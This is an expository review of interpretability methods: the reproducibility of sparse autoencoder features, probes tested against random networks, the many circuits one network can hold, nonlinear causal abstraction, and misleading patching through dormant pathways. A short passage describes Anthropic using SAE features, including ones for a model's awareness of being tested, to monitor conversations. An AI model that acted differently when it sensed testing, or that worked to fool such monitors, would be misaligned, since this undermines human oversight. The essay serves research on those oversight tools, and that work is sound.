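Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Here are some of their results for the same layer and dictionary size:

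| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. JumpReLU and TopK explain the same share of the variance, but TopK has three times as many unstable features, so researchers can't judge how far to trust a dictionary from reconstruction quality alone. The share of unstable features in the TopK SAE with 64 active features fell with more training, but leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

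### Measuring and raising consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, think others have been too pessimistic about whether SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn the same features. They want researchers to report this consistency routinely, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. Their measure pairs the features of two runs one to one and averages the pairs' absolute cosine similarities. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical apart from order and sign. With well-chosen settings, TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80.

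They also give a theoretical reason for optimism. A dictionary meets the spark condition if no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activations. If two dictionaries both meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset, they must be the same apart from the order and scale of their features. The three directions in the earlier example meet the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because French plus code produces the same activations as negative legal language.

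For a dictionary of n features, the theorem assumes k × C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. With 16 features and k = 3, that is 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues tried this case with only 50,000 artificial examples, and TopK SAEs still recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. No dataset could come close to meeting it for a real SAE with thousands of features, and SAEs don't reconstruct real activations perfectly either.

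The average similarity of 0.80 also combines very different values for rare and common features. In the Pythia SAEs, the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, and the most common had 0.96. A researcher looking for signs of rare but dangerous behavior would be working mostly with the features that are least consistent between runs.

Runs can disagree without having failed, though. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to describe data with 80 true ones, its features matched the true ones at 0.95 but those of other runs at only 0.77. The SAE had more features than it needed, so there were several good ways to represent the same true feature, and different runs learned different ones. Runs can also agree on a misleading feature. If sparsity favors a combined "blue square" feature, every run may learn it, just as every ordination of a long gradient produces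 an arch.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than a standard ReLU SAE, while Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. The studies used different measures and settings, which may explain the conflict. For example, a standard SAE with many rarely active features would do badly on an average over all features. Until someone compares the methods under the same conditions, a claim that one type of SAE is more reproducible should include the measure used.

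Nelson and colleagues redesigned the SAE to try to make both the dictionary and the codes reproducible. They allowed feature strengths to be negative, so one direction can replace two opposite ones. They also added a penalty that keeps features nearly perpendicular if they are active on similar inputs. In one version, the encoder refines the codes over five steps instead of computing them in one.

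On artificial data with 40 active features per input, two ordinary TopK SAEs agreed on only about 8 of them, while two SAEs with all three changes agreed on nearly all 40. On activations from Pythia-160M, ordinary SAEs agreed on roughly 23 of 40. Allowing negative strengths alone raised this to about 31, but adding the penalty lowered it to 28, and adding the five-step encoder lowered it to 22, slightly worse than the ordinary SAEs. The version with all three changes had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute its low agreement to the difficulty of training it. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the artificial ones, are not sums of a few directions from a fixed list.

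The redesign barely changed how well the features performed on standard tests. Two of the four reported scores are also hard to interpret. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that these metrics fail basic checks and recommends against using them.

### Networks that differ by a rotation

So far, only the SAE's seed has varied. When the language model itself is trained from a different seed, rotation becomes a problem again, this time across the whole network. The layers of a transformer, the usual design for language models, all read from and add to a shared list of activations called the residual stream. If we rotate this list and adjust every weight that reads from it or writes to it, the network computes the same function, apart from complications in how some models rescale their activations. We therefore shouldn't expect two networks trained from different seeds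 to use the same axes.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one copy usually failed on the others, and in most layers it did worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then found the single rotation that best mapped one copy's activations onto another's for the same texts. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked uniformly random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give 32.

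The need for a rotation seems well established for these networks, but the evidence that they share features after rotation is weaker. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's account of the same experiments, reports that random noise with the same averages and covariances as the activations scored between 94% and 98%. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that the covariances line up.

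Before any rotation, the SAE directions of different networks had an average similarity above 0.9. This is puzzling because after a uniformly random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the closest of 16,000 directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same initial weights and kept some of them. Paulo and Belrose warn of this problem in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, where every SAE started from the same seed. McCann notes that nobody has yet tested the rotation result on models with ten billion or more weights.

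### The strong feature hypothesis

Some of the hopes for SAEs rest on the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on features, each a direction with a single meaning. If so, a complete catalog of features would fully describe the network. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could use such a catalog to verify that a model will never lie. A weaker claim, that networks represent many things by directions, has much better support, since changing some of these directions reliably changes what a model writes.

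One objection is that the world may not divide into simple concepts for the features to match. "Dog" could be one feature or hundreds, one for each breed. A large enough SAE could even give every training example its own feature, and its dictionary would then be perfectly sparse but explain nothing.

Some parts of a computation may also represent nothing in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the text the program processes. A network might have a direction that plays a similar role, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to name it.

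A network may also follow a rule without having a feature for it. A chess program could move its knights correctly because of many small circuits, none of which represents the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation, and argued that a system can't work by explicit representations alone, since something has to act on them. For the same reason, finding a feature for Arabic text only begins to explain how the network recognizes Arabic. We would still have to find out whether the feature responds to the alphabet or to the grammar.

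Finally, a concept may need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite a finding that a group of SAE features for GPT-2 represents the days of the week as a loop. A loop needs at least two dimensions, and an SAE could cover it with seven directions or some other number, so the loop would be a better unit than any single direction.

SAE features may still be meaningful, but a long list of interpretable features doesn't show that we have a complete account of the network, because the features researchers can name are the ones that fit the hypothesis.

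### Features as a way to find hypotheses

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are useful for finding concepts nobody had thought of, but poor at handling concepts researchers have already chosen.

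The negative results they review all start from a known concept. On 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier that used SAE features did no better than an ordinary regression on the activations. This makes sense because the SAE's reconstruction loses information and adds none. Asking a model to write about a chosen subject worked better than turning up an SAE feature. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research lower priority.

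The positive results come from studies that don't start with a chosen concept. In one, researchers used an SAE to list concepts in news headlines and then looked for the ones that predicted how many readers clicked. Seed dependence does less harm here, because researchers can later confirm or reject each candidate by testing it on new headlines. A second run might suggest other candidates, which is a reason to do several runs. Ecologists defend co-occurrence networks in much the same way. This defense doesn't cover claims that a list of concepts is complete.

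### Other units in use by 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, continued to use SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June describes how researchers look for features that are active in worrying conversations, such as features for distress or for the model's awareness that it is being tested, and then use some of them to monitor other conversations. A short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax. The update addresses this with an SAE trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of the conversation.

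In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature of the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time. But they were worse for telling one turn from nine others, with 74% accuracy compared to 95% for the ordinary features. So the better unit depends on the question, even for the same model and text.

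Other units depend more on what the network does with its activations. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. A cross-layer transcoder does this across several layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* is a known-answer test of this method, using a task that GPT-2 Small performs by a mechanism researchers already understood.

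In July 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced another unit in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) summarizes their Jacobian lens as measuring an activation's average effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts. The researchers use the lens to find concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Naming a unit by its effects is better grounded than naming it only by the inputs that activate it. But an average can hide effects that differ between contexts, and the method isn't designed to find anything the model never puts into words.

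Some researchers have returned to studying the weights. OpenAI has trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections to trace. In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed splitting the weights of ordinary networks into components that add up to the original weights. They look for components such that, on any one input, the network gives nearly the same output when all but a few are removed. Because the components have to perform the network's own computation, this method avoids some of the arbitrariness of a dictionary fitted to activations.

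The old indeterminacy is still there, however. Suppose that a table of weights is the sum of two simple components, W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, where v₁ and v₂ are the input patterns to which the components respond and u₁ and u₂ are what they write. Exactly the same table is

W = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ

which is a 45-degree turn of the kind that Thurstone faced. If v₁ and v₂ are at right angles and some inputs contain only v₁, the first version needs one component for them and the second needs two, so sparsity favors the first. If the two patterns always occur together in equal amounts, the second version needs only one component where the first needs two, and the method would merge them.

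## Probes, circuits and patching: testing claims about a network's parts

Once researchers have chosen a unit, they make claims about it, such as that one layer of a network represents the sentiment of a sentence. The quickest way to get evidence for such a claim is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. If a probe can distinguish favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones using only the sixth layer's activations, this suggests, but does not prove, that the network has computed the sentiment by that layer.

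### Sentiment in an untrained network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. Several principal components of the activations correlated with sentiment, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions.

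The neuroscientists got this result because they tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. The same mistake could explain some of the correlations in BERT. Activations for 300 sentences have at most 299 principal components, and about 15 of those would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. But this mistake doesn't explain the probe's success on new sentences. The probe probably succeeds because even a random network produces different activations for different words, so its average activations for a sentence still depend on whether the sentence contains "awful" or "wonderful". The probe can use these averages to learn which words go with which sentiment, even if the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

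Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend running the same analysis on several copies of the network with random weights. If r of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

They applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 20 random copies each time. The sentiment probe did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but on no layer did it do significantly better than on the random copies, although the gap grew in the later layers. The part-of-speech probe passed the test only in the middle layers. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, and in the last layers it did clearly better on the trained network than on the random copies.

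With only 20 copies, the test is not very sensitive. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If a single random copy matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 0.095, so a layer that beats 19 of the 20 copies can still fail at the 5% level.

If a probe predicts sentiment more accurately from a trained network's activations than from a random network's, training made sentiment easier to read from the activations, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. If the probe does no better on the trained network, there is no evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment, though it might still use the information about words that a random network also preserves.

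The result also depends on what the researcher randomizes. For the place names, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network, and randomized the layers after them. The embeddings already contained some information about where places are, so this tested whether the later layers added anything. Randomizing the embeddings too would have tested whether training mattered at all. Ecologists made a similar choice about which totals to preserve when they shuffled their tables.

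### Labels for random features

SAE features can also seem meaningful in a random network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of those models. They had a language model label 100 features per SAE. To score the labels, they showed a language model passages with some words marked and asked whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature.

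The scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word entered the network as fresh random noise, and the labels scored close to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it does not reliably distinguish structure the network learned from structure already in the text.

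The features did differ in how many words they responded to. In the randomized networks they mostly responded to one word or a few, while in the later layers of the trained network they responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is zero for a feature that responds to a single word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight words. Entropy can't replace the label score, because the noise control also had high entropy, although its features meant nothing. A feature is better evidence of learning if it both responds to many different words and has an accurate label.

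Heap and colleagues acknowledge an earlier study of chess games in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one. They suggest that language differs because words and concepts are already sparse, and a random network may preserve or even increase that sparsity.

### Known answers for sparse autoencoders

Testing a method on a random network shows what it finds when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also ran the opposite check, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 features. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

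When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

Korznikov and colleagues then varied how often the features occurred, from about 1 activation in 16 to about 1 in 316,000. All four types of SAE now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A few common features account for much of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct the activations fairly well without finding the rest. Some of the features may have been too rare for any method to learn from the data, but a researcher who saw only the 71% could not tell which features were missing.

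For a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. One version never changed its initial feature directions, and another never changed the encoder weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. A third, "soft-frozen" version could adjust its directions but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the initial ones. Here are the scores they report:

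| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small differences show that high scores on these measures don't establish that an SAE has found the network's own features. The soft-frozen version's good performance is weaker evidence against SAEs than that of the versions with completely fixed parts, because training can still change its random starting directions substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point consists of 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a new, perpendicular one. Training can set the new one freely, and 2,304 dimensions leave plenty of room to learn something useful.

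### Many circuits in one small network

Researchers often try to explain a whole computation by finding a circuit, a subset of the network that produces the behavior on its own, and working out what each part of the circuit does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many such explanations one network has, using networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

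Their first example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They tried every circuit in this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

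A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. The interpretations of later neurons have to agree with those of earlier ones, which rules out some combinations but often leaves many. "The number of inputs that are 1" describes the neuron in this example better than either gate, but it wasn't among the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues allowed.

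Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Another, with different intermediate steps, checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. For each algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, then tested whether changing those neurons had the effect expected under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

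When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Requiring correct effects under intervention therefore ruled out many explanations but rarely left only one.

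Small networks that compute one logic gate have spare capacity, which may inflate these counts. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A large language model also computes many things with the same neurons. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to logic gates.

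Researchers can also test a method on a network whose algorithm they chose. Tracr, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. If a method returns a different program from the one compiled, the method is flawed. Returning the right program is weaker evidence that the method works on trained networks, because compiled networks are much tidier.

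### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a network implements an algorithm. Under this theory, a network does so if changing its internal state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

A common test case is the sentence "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to", which a language model should complete with "Anna". A simple algorithm for this has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other person. To look for this variable in a network, a researcher runs the network on this sentence and on one in which Anna is the giver, then copies the part of the activations that supposedly stores the variable from the second run into the first. If the network implements the algorithm this way, it should now answer "Ben". The interchange intervention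 accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers first re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates, using a function called the alignment map. Most allow only linear maps, in effect rotations, and search for the one that gives the highest accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction to linear maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that for any network and any algorithm, some alignment map then matches the two perfectly if a few conditions hold. The network and the algorithm must both solve the task, and the set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must always produce different activations, every layer must be able to produce every output, and the network must have enough neurons in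 the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

The proof works because the activations contain everything about the input. A flexible enough map can therefore identify the sentence the network is processing, calculate the algorithm's variable itself, and choose new activations that make the remaining layers produce the required answer. As with the sentiment probe, the researcher's tool performs the computation that is then attributed to the network.

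The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, and a computer might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps and tested them on held-out examples. On the task with two names, the maps reached 100% accuracy for Pythia models with random weights. They also worked well for fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, although these models never learned the task. The proof requires the network to solve the task, but in practice the maps worked without this condition. For one algorithm on another task, however, accuracy stayed near 50%, probably because the maps were still too simple.

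Linear maps were more informative. For the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only after full training, whereas the most flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start. Restricting the map therefore makes the test meaningful, but only if the network stores the variable linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks store some things in other ways. Koopmans and Reiersol warned economists in 1950 against choosing assumptions to make a parameter identifiable. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Until someone finds one, researchers could report accuracy at several levels of flexibility, for both the trained network and random copies.

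### Patching through a dormant pathway

Even a linear map can lead to a false conclusion about where a network stores a variable. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has one input, x, and three hidden neurons with activations h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first neuron has no effect on the output, the second could affect it but is always zero, and only the third passes the input on.

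Suppose we run this network on the input 1 and patch in activations from a run on the input 5:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, first neuron patched | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, second neuron patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, third neuron patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, h₁ + h₂ patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

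In the last row, we patch the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The patch sets h₁ + h₂ to 5, its value in the other run, and leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The third neuron stays at 1, and no input to this network would produce the activations 3, 2 and 1. The output changes to 5, as it would if we had patched the third neuron. The first neuron supplied the difference between the two runs, and the patch moved part of that difference to the second neuron, which can affect the output but never does in normal use. The change in output could therefore mislead us into concluding that the network stores its input in this direction.

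Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences with two names. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand how this model picks the right name, and one of its MLP layers (layers of ordinary neurons) played almost no part. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless let the computer search this layer for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. They also searched the residual stream at the same depth, which does carry the relevant signal:

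| What they patched | Reduction in log-odds of the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the MLP layer | 47% | 4% |
| Same direction, minus the part that later steps ignore | 14% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| Same direction, minus the part that later steps ignore | 128% | 63% |

A reduction of 100% would make the two names equally likely. Without a patch, the odds in favor of the right name are typically about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 47% brings them down to about 6 to 1. Patching one direction has a large effect while replacing the whole layer has none, which is suspicious. The third row shows that most of the effect disappears after removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, which confirms the suspicion. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all its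 effect under the same check. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the MLP layer have no effect on what follows, so a search has many inactive directions to draw on.

Dormant pathways may also explain why researchers could change a model's output about a fact by adjusting weights in a layer that didn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit doesn't establish where the model stores the fact.

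According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and other developers of the method replied in 2024 that its explanations can still be used to predict and control the model's behavior. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to control the model, at least on inputs like those tested, but it doesn't support a claim about how the model works when nobody is patching it.

There is also a deeper difficulty with calling the pathway an illusion, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledge for their three-neuron example. The output can also be written as

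2h₂ + h₃ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

For the input x, the three terms are x, −x and x. Someone who took h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ as the units would say that the network has three active pathways, two of which cancel. Patching h₁ + h₂ disturbs the cancellation, and nothing in this description is dormant. This is the old problem of rotated axes, and we can't resolve it by observing the network's behavior. Makelov and colleagues reply that in GPT-2 a similar change of axes would have to mix activations from different parts of the model, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. This makes the original description more natural for GPT-2, but only if the architecture divides the model into the right parts.

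### What rerunning a network can settle

LaLonde could never observe the same man both with and without job training, so he had to compare different people. An interpretability researcher can run the same network on the same sentence twice and change a single activation the second time. Because nothing else differs, no omitted variable can distort the comparison, and the researcher can calculate the patch's effect on that sentence. In the terms of Méloux and colleagues, the effect of a fully specified patch is identifiable, but whether the mechanism resides in the patched component is not.

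One reason is that a network may have backups. Suppose either of two components can produce the right answer alone. Removing just one changes nothing, because the other takes over, so a researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. A researcher looking for circuits could find one containing only the first component or one containing only the second, and either would reproduce the behavior perfectly. Researchers have found such backups in large language models, where later components partly compensate when an earlier one is missing.

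Joshi and colleagues describe this as confusing a sufficient cause with a necessary one. They recommend testing for sufficiency by putting the component's activity into a run where the behavior is absent, and for necessity by disrupting it in a run where the behavior is present. Removing components in pairs or larger groups would also reveal some backups. But a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so researchers need a hypothesis about which groups to try.

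Researchers also can't determine which variables to patch by doing more patching. In the three-neuron network, one researcher might patch h₁, h₂ and h₃, and another might patch h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂ and h₃. Each would measure every effect exactly and could predict the other's results, but they would still disagree about how many pathways the network has. An economist with a perfect experiment on prices also has to decide whether to treat "food" as one good or as hundreds, but goods have names and separate prices to guide that choice.

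### Stating the assumptions

Economists still argue about identification, but they now expect anyone who claims a causal effect to state the assumptions behind it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask interpretability researchers to do the same. They want a paper's abstract to say whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, how it identifies the effect. The paper should also list its assumptions in a numbered section, test the most important ones or say what evidence would count against them, and explain how its conclusions would change if those assumptions failed.

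For the GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every pathway that contributes to the behavior and that patching doesn't activate dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues later examined the second assumption for patches to single directions. If the original researchers had listed it, others might have thought of testing it sooner.

Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probes. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers presented a measure such as a circuit's accuracy as if it supported the causal claim by itself, and three more did so in part. One person coded all the papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so we can't generalize these figures to the whole field.

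They then had two people code 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has such a section. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a measure of performance in place of an argument about identification.

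The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu themselves raise a better objection, that authors might copy a standard list of assumptions into every paper without thinking about it. Stating an assumption also doesn't make it plausible. Sims called the exclusion restrictions in the big macroeconomic models incredible, though he could do so only because the models' builders had written them down in full.

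### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues focus on the words researchers use, and distinguish three levels of causal claim, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first is that two things go together, the second is that changing one changes the other on average, and the third is that a particular output would have been different if a particular activation had been different. Evidence for one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. A probe gives evidence only for the first level, and a patching experiment usually gives evidence for the second.

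Joshi and colleagues applied this scheme to 186 claims from 50 papers. For roughly half, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. Typical examples were saying that a component "encodes" a concept, or calling something "the" circuit for a behavior, after a patching experiment that couldn't rule out other circuits. They call these potential gaps, since "encodes" may just be a habit of the field.

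They ask researchers to state what quantity they want to know, which interventions they allow, and which explanations they can't tell apart with their evidence. Which explanations they can't tell apart depends on the interventions. Two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, if a concept such as sentiment always changes with the topic in the texts a researcher gives a network, no analysis of those texts can separate the two, but adding texts in which only the sentiment changes might.

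How much a researcher needs to identify also depends on the purpose. A linear classifier can predict a property from activations known only up to a linear change of coordinates, because it can adjust to any such change. Steering a model may require only the group of directions related to a concept. Editing one piece of knowledge without affecting others requires the individual directions, so SAE features that change from run to run would be a more serious problem for editing.

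### Checking labels by hand

Automated scores usually test only whether a feature's label predicts when the feature is active. A slower check would follow Freedman's advice to economists to spend more shoe leather on collecting relevant evidence. For example, a feature labeled "French text" might respond to the French language, to accented letters, or to any mention of France. Random passages from the internet will rarely distinguish these possibilities, because French texts usually contain accents and often mention France. A researcher could instead write French sentences without accents, Portuguese sentences with them, and English sentences about Paris, and see which activate the feature.

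The label "French text" also implies something about the feature's effects. If the model uses the feature to write French, suppressing it should make the model worse at continuing a French text but not a Spanish one. Construct validity calls for this kind of prediction. If suppressing the feature has no effect, the label may still describe what activates it, but the researcher hasn't shown that the model uses it.

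Nobody can check 100,000 labels this way, but a random sample is enough to estimate how many are wrong. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen labels fail, probably between 13% and 29% of the dictionary's labels are wrong. The sample has to be random because researchers are likely to pick the features with the clearest labels as examples. Mixing in features from a randomized network, without telling the person checking which network each feature came from, would also help.
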